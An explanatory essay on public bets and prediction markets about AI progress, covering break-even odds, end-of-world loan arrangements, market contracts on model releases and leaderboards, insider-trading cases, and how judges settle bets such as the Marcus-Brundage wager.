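Some people also accept poor odds because they want others to see them betting. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The break-even probability is 91%, but the engineer said the odds were meant "to make the bet interesting", so they may be weak evidence of the engineer's confidence.

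David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record, was open about a similar motive. He bet $1,000 against $2,000 that US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. His opponent was Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal welfare charities and is sceptical that AI will soon transform the world. Grilo (2025) reports in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* that Manheim considered the odds close to fair and mainly wanted to put his pessimism on record. A reader objected that bets are more informative when both sides expect a good profit. Manheim's admission is more informative here, though, because it places his probability near the break-even of one in three. A bet he thought very profitable would have shown only that his probability was higher than that.

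### Waiting several years to be paid

Helm-Burger could win a third of his stake. Even if he were certain to win, that would be a return of about 3.8% a year from the offer in April 2022 to the deadline in January 2030. A reader complained that an index fund would do better. At 5% a year, roughly the long-run return on global stocks after inflation, $1,500 would earn about $690 over the same period.

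This comparison is fair only if the bettor sets the stake aside as cash, which the terms did not require. Helm-Burger could keep his $1,500 invested and collect the $500 on top if he won. He would still have to wait until January 2030 for the $500, which, discounted at 5% a year, was worth about $340 when Barnett and Besiroglu made the offer.

Helm-Burger could also win sooner than the offerers. Two of the seven milestones had arguably happened by July 2025, and being paid then would have earned him about 9% a year on his stake. The offerers could not have won before 2030, because a milestone could still happen in the last month.

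When someone else holds the stakes, bettors give up what their money could have earned elsewhere until the bet is settled. Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, collects both sides' money at the start and eventually gives it to charity. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern ranks the site's open bets, adjusting for what the money could have earned in a stock index, and calls the site dysfunctional and poorly structured.

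### Besiroglu's repeated contracts

Besiroglu had described a way to shorten the wait in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), and he and Barnett offered it as an option with their bet. The two sides make a long-term bet but review it at fixed intervals, every five years in the original description and every two in the offer. A review has four steps:

1. Each bettor privately gives a trusted intermediary a current probability for the event.
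2. The intermediary announces both probabilities at once.
3. The bettors can end the bet. The payout then depends on how far the average of the two new probabilities is from the probability at which they originally bet.
4. Each bettor has to accept a further bet, on either side, at the probability that bettor has just reported.

Suppose Ann and Ben stake $500 each at even odds, with Ann betting that the event will happen. Two years later, Ann reports a probability of 80% and Ben reports 50%. The average is 65%, which is 15 points above the original 50%, so Ben pays Ann 15% of the $1,000 pot, or $150.

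The last step discourages lying. If Ben falsely reported 20%, the average would be 50% and he would owe nothing. But Ann could then demand a further bet at 20%, putting up $200 against Ben's $800. Ben would expect to lose $300 on this bet, because he really thinks the event has a 50% chance, and he would have saved only $150 on the old one. If the new pot were only $500, he would expect to lose $150, exactly what he had saved. The compulsory bet therefore has to be more than half the size of the original for lying to cost more than it saves. Besiroglu saw the need for large follow-up bets but suggested only that they be "a non-trivial fraction" of the existing ones.

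One reader pointed out that one bettor could owe the other money even if neither had changed their mind. If Ann had believed 70% and Ben 40% from the start, their average would have stayed at 55%, and Ben would owe $50 at the first review because the original odds favoured Ann. Besiroglu replied that lopsided odds are a problem with any bet.

Another reader doubted that two people who think each other irrational would move closer to the truth, and suggested betting on nearer events they disagree about. That is probably better when such events exist. The repeated contracts pay people for predicting what the two will later believe, so a review settles very little if both are stubborn.

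### When money may be worth less to the winner

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have another reason to avoid ordinary bets: if they are right, they may be dead when the payment is due, or money may no longer buy much. Helm-Burger said this did not worry him, because he was betting on frightening progress rather than on the catastrophe, and he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

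To include this problem in the break-even formula, let v be the value to the bettor of a dollar received after winning, relative to a dollar paid after losing. The break-even probability is then S ÷ (S + vW).

| Value of a dollar after winning (v) | Equal stakes | Risking $1,500 to win $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 94% |
| 0 | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |

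A bettor who thinks advanced AI is 70% likely by the deadline could therefore reasonably refuse an even bet on it, so a refusal would not show that the bettor doubts the date.

### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity, solved this problem by reversing the order of payment. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI beyond human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2017) published the detailed terms, which Yudkowsky wrote:

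- If biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended.
- Caplan also wins if a person who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, though he would have trouble collecting.
- If the official price index becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another or ask a third party.
- The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him, and Caplan's heirs can collect it.

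If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had $100 to spend in the meantime, and if Caplan is right, he will double his money in 13 years, a return of 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Apart from the publicity, the two were almost the same. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030, and he wouldn't have had to repay that loan either if the world ended. The ordinary loan would therefore have been cheaper than the bet, however likely he thought the catastrophe was. His acceptance doesn't show how likely he thought it was, and he himself said that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view.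 He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's record to save the world.

Other people have since made larger deals of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. The table shows the interest rates, above inflation, that Colbourn or Yudkowsky will have paid if the world survives and they repay in full.

| Who paid first | Amount | Repayment, adjusted for inflation | Yearly interest |
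|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, to Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo, for Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce, for Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan, to Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | More than 19% |

Grilo and a forum member who goes only by "bruce" sent their money to organisations that campaign for a pause, not to Colbourn.

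### Cheaper loans and the risk of default

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) calculated whether the bet was worthwhile for him as the lender. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €10,000 in stocks growing at 5% a year would become about €12,000. Colbourn promised to repay €20,000, so Grilo had to expect to receive at least 60% of that on average to do as well as he would in stocks. He expected 90%. Since he put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, almost all of the other 10% was the risk that Colbourn would not pay.

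A reader told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could instead borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him without a stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but feared that the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700, less than the €20,000 in the bet. However, he could have lost his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell.

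Colbourn bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, and because he thought that money for campaigning in 2024 would do more good than twice as much in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Another reader thought it slightly harmful for people to present a financially losing bet as a statement of belief when they hoped the publicity would make up for the loss. This seems a fair warning against inferring a bettor's probability from such odds, but the deal may still have made sense to him as a way of raising money for a cause.

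The pessimist needs to be able to spend the money, but the optimist needs security for the repayment. Colbourn considered offering a house as collateral, but had heard that a court probably would not enforce the contract. He also considered having a third party hold the repayment. Readers objected that a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the catastrophe than someone who makes no bet. An unsecured promise avoids this problem, but the optimist must then rely on the honesty and savings of someone who expects a catastrophe.

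*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) uses a deed instead of a bet. In it, Colbourn promised two gifts, each conditional on more than a billion people being alive on its due date. bruce warned that a court might not enforce the deed either. Splitting the repayment helps because the lender finds out after 16 months whether the borrower keeps the promise.

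In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he thinks a sincere AI pessimist would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, but that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The discussion of Grilo's bet suggests two replies. One is that extra cash is useful only to someone who would otherwise run out of it before the end, and many pessimists have savings they don't plan to spend. The other is that Colbourn did want to borrow but could not get a bank loan.

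### Grilo's standing offers

In January 2025 Grilo also offered an ordinary bet of $10,000 a side against short AI timelines. Under the terms in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo would pay if the forecasting site Metaculus resolved a question by the end of 2028 confirming that superintelligent AI had arrived. Otherwise the other person would pay in January 2029. Grilo approached several prominent people who worry about AI, but none accepted, and Grilo concluded that people probably refused such bets because they did not really believe in short timelines.

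His readers gave other explanations. One expected superintelligence to be bad news and said that winnings paid afterwards would be worth little. This reader preferred to receive $10,000 at the start, and would not promise to repay double but would start to consider repaying $15,000. Another asked why someone worried about AI would tie up $10,000 in a bet instead of donating it to make AI safer. A third noticed that the Metaculus question measured the time between a weaker AGI and superintelligence, so a dispute about the weaker AGI could cancel the bet.

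Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for the risk of not being paid. If the deadline gives the bettor a 60% chance of winning, and a winner has an 80% chance of receiving the money, the expected gain on a $10,000 stake is (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4) × $10,000 = $800. With a 50% chance of winning, the same bettor would expect to lose $1,000. But Grilo's calculation doesn't include any fall in the value of money. If a dollar were worth only half as much after superintelligence arrived, the bettor with the 60% chance would expect to lose $1,600. Grilo acknowledged that no deadline would satisfy someone pessimistic enough about being paid. The lack of takers is therefore poor evidence that people don't believe the timelines they state.

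Some negotiations failed. One person proposed that Grilo pay $50,000 immediately and receive $75,000 if AI could not do a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. Grilo declined, saying that $50,000 was a large part of his savings and that he too expected AI to automate most software engineering by then. Grilo also offered to bet Thomas Kwa, a forum member, $12,000 against $4,000 that world energy use would not jump by more than 25% in any year before 2035. Kwa had put the chance of such a jump above 25%, the break-even probability at those odds, so he expected a small profit. He declined because he thought financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely, and because a bet of a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

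The unemployment bet with Manheim did go ahead, and it avoids the problem of worthless winnings. Manheim said the money would be worth more to him if he was right, because he would receive it in a bad economy. In the formula, this makes v greater than 1, so he could accept a lower chance of winning.

### Payment terms in a 2026 growth bet

The written terms of a much larger bet from August 2026 address several of these problems. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that AI will cause an economic explosion by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. At these stakes, his side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%.

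According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the parties adjust every payment for inflation and settle as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. They keep their stakes until then, so nobody gives up investment returns by waiting. Nobody holds security, and the document calls the bet an "honor commitment backed by reputation". The agreement is three separate two-person bets. MacAskill's is with Moll, so he does not depend on Ho's ability to pay. Albanie and Cohen both bet against Ho, who will owe them a total of $200,000 at the same time if they win.

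The terms do not adjust for what money will be worth to the winners. If an extra dollar mattered half as much to a winner because their country had suddenly become richer, their break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. A dollar might matter twice as much to a winner who had lost a job to the same AI systems, which would lower the break-even to 11%.

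## Prediction markets on AI products and releases

In a prediction market, users trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. They can buy contracts at any price someone else will accept, and sell them before anyone knows the outcome. Two people who bet directly against each other have to find each other, agree on odds and usually wait for the outcome.

### How a price implies a probability

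Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, offers contracts on what Anthropic will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. A buyer of "Yes" bets that the valuation will fall within a given range, and a buyer of "No" bets that it won't. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be* listed these prices for five of the ranges:

| Valuation | Price of Yes | Price of No | Probability displayed |
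|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 2.4¢ | 99.4¢ | 1.5% |
| $1.25 to $1.50 trillion | 7.8¢ | 94.9¢ | 6.5% |
| $1.50 to $1.75 trillion | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | 65.5% |
| $1.75 to $2.00 trillion | 21¢ | 85¢ | 18% |
| $2.00 to $2.25 trillion | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | 7% |

Someone who buys Yes at 68.3¢ gains 31.7¢ or loses 68.3¢, so the break-even probability is 68.3%. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to make 6.7¢ a share. One who puts it at 50% can buy No at 37.3¢ and expect to make 12.7¢. Buying Yes pushes its price up, and buying No pushes the price of Yes down. The price stops moving when few people still see a bargain on either side, so it can serve as a rough average of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more.

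The price only narrows the probability to a range. Buying No at 37.3¢ amounts to selling Yes at 62.7¢, so anyone who puts the chance between 62.7% and 68.3% has no reason to trade. Polymarket displays 65.5%, the midpoint of that range. For a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, the range runs from 3.2% to 11.1%, so nobody would have a profitable trade even if the true chance were half the displayed 7%, or one and a half times it.

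Prices for near-certain events can also stay slightly too low because traders have to wait for their payout. If a savings account earns 4% a year, someone who is certain to win in a year will pay only about 96¢ for a share that pays out $1.

### Venues with and without money

People trade with real money on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange. Manifold has a similar trading system that uses play money. Metaculus users each submit a probability instead of trading, and the site combines them.

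| Venue | What participants risk | Source of the probability | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency | Trading | Holders of another cryptocurrency, by vote |
| Kalshi | US dollars | Trading | Kalshi |
| Manifold | Play money | Trading | Usually whoever wrote the question |
| Metaculus | A public score | Individual forecasts, with more weight on recent ones | Metaculus staff |

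A confident trader with $100,000 can move a Polymarket price a lot, making it more accurate if the trader is well informed and less accurate if not. On Metaculus, the same person is one forecaster among many. Because Manifold uses play money, its users lose little when they are wrong, but they can also ask questions that would attract few gamblers, such as how fast METR's time horizon will double.

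### What traders bet on

Most of the AI contracts that attract money concern launch dates, rankings and stock market valuations. One of the busier ones was on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 by the end of November 2025. It drew 3,568 traders and $6 million in trades, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket. Google released the model that month, and the contract resolved to Yes. A related contract, on whether any Gemini 3 model would score at least 1,500 on a public leaderboard by the end of the year, drew 821 traders and $485,000 in trades, also according to Struct.

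Polymarket regularly offers contracts with titles such as "best AI model" on which company's model will lead the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on a given day. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Mousterou (2025) recorded early prices in a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The newsletter The Deep View gave prices from December 2025 in *Prediction markets*. The October 2026 prices below come from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, or Sun Media.

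| When | Day in question | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Google 83%, OpenAI 13% |
| December 2025 | End of June 2026 | Google 65% |
| Late spring 2026 | End of June 2026 | Anthropic 92%, OpenAI 3% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% |

In December, traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June, but within about six months they gave it at most 5%. The December price could still have been reasonable, since a 65% favourite should lose about one time in three, but the change suggests how little anyone can know about the ranking half a year ahead. Prices close to the deadline are usually more lopsided. Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the best AI model at the end of November* records that some traders paid between 3¢ and 4¢ for a share in OpenAI leading at the end of November 2025, and lost their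 money.

All of these launch and ranking contracts would have settled the same way even if hardly anyone had used the product afterwards. Prediction markets need a source that provides a clear answer on a fixed day. A leaderboard provides one every day at noon, whereas companies announce user numbers when they choose. Manifold's questions on AI revenue come closer to measuring deployment, but traders bet only play money on them.

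### Prices that nobody corrects

Traders correct a wrong price only if doing so pays. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31* showed a 9% chance for Alibaba, although nobody had traded shares in that outcome. Amazon also had a 9% chance, with $86 traded.

Several companies could win on this contract, because each needed to lead only once. Even so, the probabilities of the eleven least favoured companies look too high. They added up to 111%, which implies that on average more than one of them would take first place that year, and the group included Amazon and the Chinese food delivery company Meituan. A trader who was sure that Amazon's real chance was 1% could have bought 100 No shares at 91¢ for $91, but the expected profit by December was only $8, hardly enough to justify the research.

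An even smaller contract, Polymarket's *Best AI model on May 23*, had nine options and only one possible winner, yet the probabilities added up to 109%. In theory, anyone could have bought No on all nine for $7.91 and collected $8 whichever model won. The gap between buying and selling prices would probably have wiped out the 9¢ profit. Traders had put less than $2,400 in total across the nine options.

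Prices on larger contracts can also look odd. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench on the morning of 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark whose makers keep rewriting the problems. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August, bids for Anthropic were close to 60¢, but a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of only 35% and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%. Someone who trusted the panel could have expected to make about 25¢ a share by betting against Anthropic. The traders may still have been right, since Anthropic's model was two points ahead at the time.

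The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would win. One such company, Abacus.AI, already held fifth place. If an unlisted company wins, all nine contracts pay nothing, so a trader could correctly predict that Anthropic will beat OpenAI and Google and still lose.

### What counts as "released" or "best"

Polymarket's Gemini 3.0 contract counted an open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join as a release, but not a closed beta. Google also had to announce the release publicly. A model called Gemini 3.0 Pro or a clear successor to Gemini 2.0 under another name would qualify, but another version of Gemini 2.5 would not. These rules settle most arguments in advance, though under them a product counts as public while most people are still waiting for access.

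Polymarket worded a contract about itself less carefully. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would open its American platform before the end of 2025. In November, Polymarket admitted a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether the platform had gone "live". By early December the dispute had gone to a blockchain vote, as Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports. Under the Gemini contract's wording, admitting a few testers would not have counted.

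Similar disputes arise outside technology. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, and traders on Kalshi and Polymarket argued over whether she had "performed". Kalshi's market on the show's performers had drawn $47.3 million in trades, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The outcome of a contract on rankings can depend as much on the leaderboard's settings as on the models. Chatbot Arena has an option called style control, which adjusts the scores because voters tend to favour long and neatly formatted answers. For 30 November 2025, Polymarket offered one contract with style control off (rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November*) and another with it on (Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November*). Both used the same website at the same minute, but different companies could have won them. Both broke ties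 alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie. The end-of-2026 version keeps alphabetical order as the last tie-breaker, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*.

A trader also has to check which leaderboard a contract uses. Google's best model ranked sixteenth on LiveBench's coding section in August 2026, yet by mid-October Polymarket's traders had made Google the clear favourite to have the "best AI model". New releases may explain some of the difference, but the LiveBench contract also measures whether code is correct, while the "best AI model" contract measures which answers people like.

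### Suspicious bets on OpenAI and Google

Hundreds of people may know a launch date in advance, which is unusual for something people bet on. Polymarket's trades are public, so outsiders can look for patterns in them, although the account holders' names are not public. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possible insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. WIRED published the analysis, and Slashdot quotes it in *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

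- In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, a new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.
- In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.
- In December 2025, four accounts made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, as The Information reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

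These patterns are suggestive, but Unusual Whales looked for new accounts with large stakes, and the browser figure covers only accounts that bet correctly. Judging how unlikely that figure was also requires knowing how many new accounts bet the other way, both in that case and before launches that were delayed. Some of the winners may have followed rumours. The Deep View doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI would risk their job for a few thousand dollars.

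OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff in early 2026 that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes the largest case, an account called AlphaRaccoon that reportedly made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. In December 2025, the account bet on 23 outcomes in Google's annual list of popular searches and got 22 right.

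On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with running the account. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The alleged profit came from bets on the search list, so the case does not test whether betting on an AI launch is a crime.

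Google said that Spagnuolo had used a tool open to all its employees, so there would be very many possible insiders. It called the betting a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave, ABC News reported in *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). By July, Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* described him as a former employee. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

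### How regulators, companies and venues responded

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees prediction markets, sued Spagnuolo on the day of the criminal charges. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check whether their rules on insider trading and confidentiality cover such markets. Many firms had written those rules for share trading, and The Information found that a growing number were extending them to prediction markets.

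Kalshi has itself punished at least one insider, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. It suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 in trades on MrBeast's videos, the Associated Press (2026) reports. Kalshi later announced that it would require traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and would set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

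Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading helps expose insiders, as Stephanie (2026) reports in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*. The OpenAI bets partly support this, since Unusual Whales could spot them only because the trades were public. But finding a suspicious account does not reveal who owns it, so someone still has to investigate.

### Whether insiders improve the market

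Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insiders. They reason that prices are meant to inform the public, and that someone who knows a launch date makes the price more accurate by trading on it. The Deep View reports that enthusiasts call insider trading "a feature, rather than a bug", and Gizmodo writes that the venues have courted insiders as a source of information.

The opposing view focuses on the people who lose money to insiders. Suppose a professional trader offers to buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a product launches, and the launch is 50% likely. Of every 100 people who respond, 10 know the answer and 90 are guessing, half of them each way. If the launch is coming, 55 people buy, and if it isn't, 45 do. A request to buy therefore raises the estimated chance of a launch to 55%, so the trader loses money on average by selling for less than 55¢. By the same reasoning, the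 trader loses money on average by paying more than 45¢ for a share.

Everyone else pays for that gap. If half the people who responded were insiders, the two prices would be 75¢ and 25¢, and most of the people guessing would leave. The insiders would then have few people to trade with, so their knowledge would barely affect the price. A small amount of insider trading can therefore make prices more accurate, but too much can destroy the market.

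The public also gains less from insider bets than their defenders assume. Dubach reports that AlphaRaccoon paid about 5¢ a share to bet that the singer d4vd would be Google's most-searched person, when the market price had implied a 0.2% chance. Even at 5¢, anyone reading the price would have thought the outcome very unlikely, but it happened. The bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch, too late to help anyone plan.

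Insider bets can also harm the employer. A company that cannot keep a launch date secret loses some control over its announcements, and the employee has broken a promise of confidentiality whether or not the bet made the market price more accurate. An employee who could delay a launch would also have a reason to do so after betting on a late one.

### How accurate the prices have been

Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of AI contracts alone. The results of such a study would depend heavily on the date of the prices it used. Prices are nearly always right just before a deadline, as when traders gave OpenAI about 3% for November 2025, but they may be little better than guesses six months before the deadline.

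The contracts are also not fully independent of one another. One launch can settle a whole series of contracts with different deadlines, and one strong model can top the monthly rankings several times in a row. A hundred settled contracts might therefore amount to only a dozen or so separate tests.

Outside the trading venues, Metaculus forecasters came within about 2% of actual AI revenue for 2025, though they could revise their estimates during the year.

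## Judges, panels and disputed outcomes

Good criteria reduce disputes, but someone still has to examine the evidence and declare who won. To settle bets on AI, people usually rely on a published number, a named judge, a panel with discretion, or a concession by the loser.

### Four ways to settle a bet

Settling a bet by a published number leaves the least room for argument. The parties to the 2026 growth bet will look up US output per person. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* name the data series, cover later revisions and provide a fallback arbiter, so neither side has to trust the other's judgement. But the number may not change when the disputed development happens. If AI could do nearly every job but laws kept it out of most workplaces, MacAskill's side would probably lose, even if it had been right about the technology.

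A named judge can settle questions that no agency measures, such as whether a picture matches its description, but both sides then depend on that person's taste, fairness and availability. Sometimes the judge is one of the bettors. Caplan is the judge of his own bet involving world output with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will try to count production that official statistics might miss, such as things that autonomous AIs build in outer space and sell to nobody. That makes up for a weakness of the official figures, but Karnofsky has to trust his opponent to count fairly. If either man dies before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, and substitutes named in the terms decide who won.

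One biased or absent person does less damage on a panel than as the sole judge, and panel members can weigh evidence that the bettors did not foresee. But the more freedom the panel has, the harder it is to know beforehand what will count, so a forecaster has to predict how the panel will rule as well as how the technology will develop.

Settling a bet by concession costs nothing, and people usually trust the result because the loser had a reason to hold out. Barnett and Besiroglu ended their seven-event bet this way before any of the events had clearly happened. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt has also conceded a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (August 2026). Without the concession, the two sides might have needed expert referees. This method works only if the loser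 is willing to admit defeat, and what persuades the loser may differ from what the written criteria required. It is also impractical in a prediction market, where thousands of people may hold each side.

| Method | What the bettors lose in precision | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published number | Little, but the number may miss what they disagree about | The agency that publishes it |
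| Named judge | Borderline cases depend on one person's reading | That person, who also has to be available years later |
| Panel with discretion | Nobody knows beforehand how much evidence will be enough | The members, and the way the bettors choose them |
| Concession | Nobody may ever apply the written criteria | The loser |

### Two offers to Elon Musk

The best-known AI bet with a panel grew out of offers that nobody accepted. In 2022 Elon Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three. The tests are to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more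 than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet. Musk did not reply.

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not take that bet either. His silence is weak evidence about his beliefs, since even Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for someone so rich.

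### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. They published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

| Task | Level of ability |
|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
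| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert |
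| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
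| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people |

Four of the ten tasks come from the 2022 offer. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking and other physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

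If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. To break even, Brundage needs a 20,000 ÷ 22,000 chance of winning, or about 91%. Marcus needs only 9%, so his acceptance shows very little about his confidence. The two added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

They also promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, with the winner's money going to a charity he chooses. The result therefore decides where $22,000 goes. Even if Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway, the break-even probability is still 91%, because winning brings his chosen charity $2,000 more than it would have received, and losing costs it $20,000. But the bet penalizes bluffing less than its size suggests, because a bettor who thinks his opponent's charity is nearly as good as his own has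 little to lose.

Three of the tasks require Pulitzer-, Oscar- or Nobel-calibre work. Brundage needs at least one of them to win, because the other seven tasks are not enough. If AI were certain to complete those seven, and the three prize tasks were independent and equally likely, each prize task would need a 55% chance for his overall chance of winning to reach 91%. If each of the other seven had a 95% chance instead, each prize task would need about 73%. One reader told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, since few people could do any of the three.

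In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also thought Brundage would probably lose, giving him a 17% chance. At that probability, his chosen charity would lose $16,260 on average.

Forecasts on related questions were much more favourable to AI. Users of the site gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. They also gave a 96% chance that at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which is similar to the three-out-of-five threshold he had offered Musk. The optimist's side of the 2022 offer therefore looked strong by 2025, but Brundage's looked weak because he had accepted an earlier deadline, a higher threshold and the added prize tasks.

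### What the judges have to decide

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the published terms do not name any. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will decide whether each task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost. The terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges should not fail a task just because nobody had built a system for it, for instance because the task had no commercial value.

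This makes it a bet about capability, and it avoids the problem Barnett and Besiroglu had with the APPS programming test, which developers had stopped using. But the judges may have to guess what a system would have done, or find someone to pay for a trial. At the suggested limit, trials of all ten tasks would cost $10 million and take 100 person-weeks to decide who receives $22,000, though most trials would probably cost far less.

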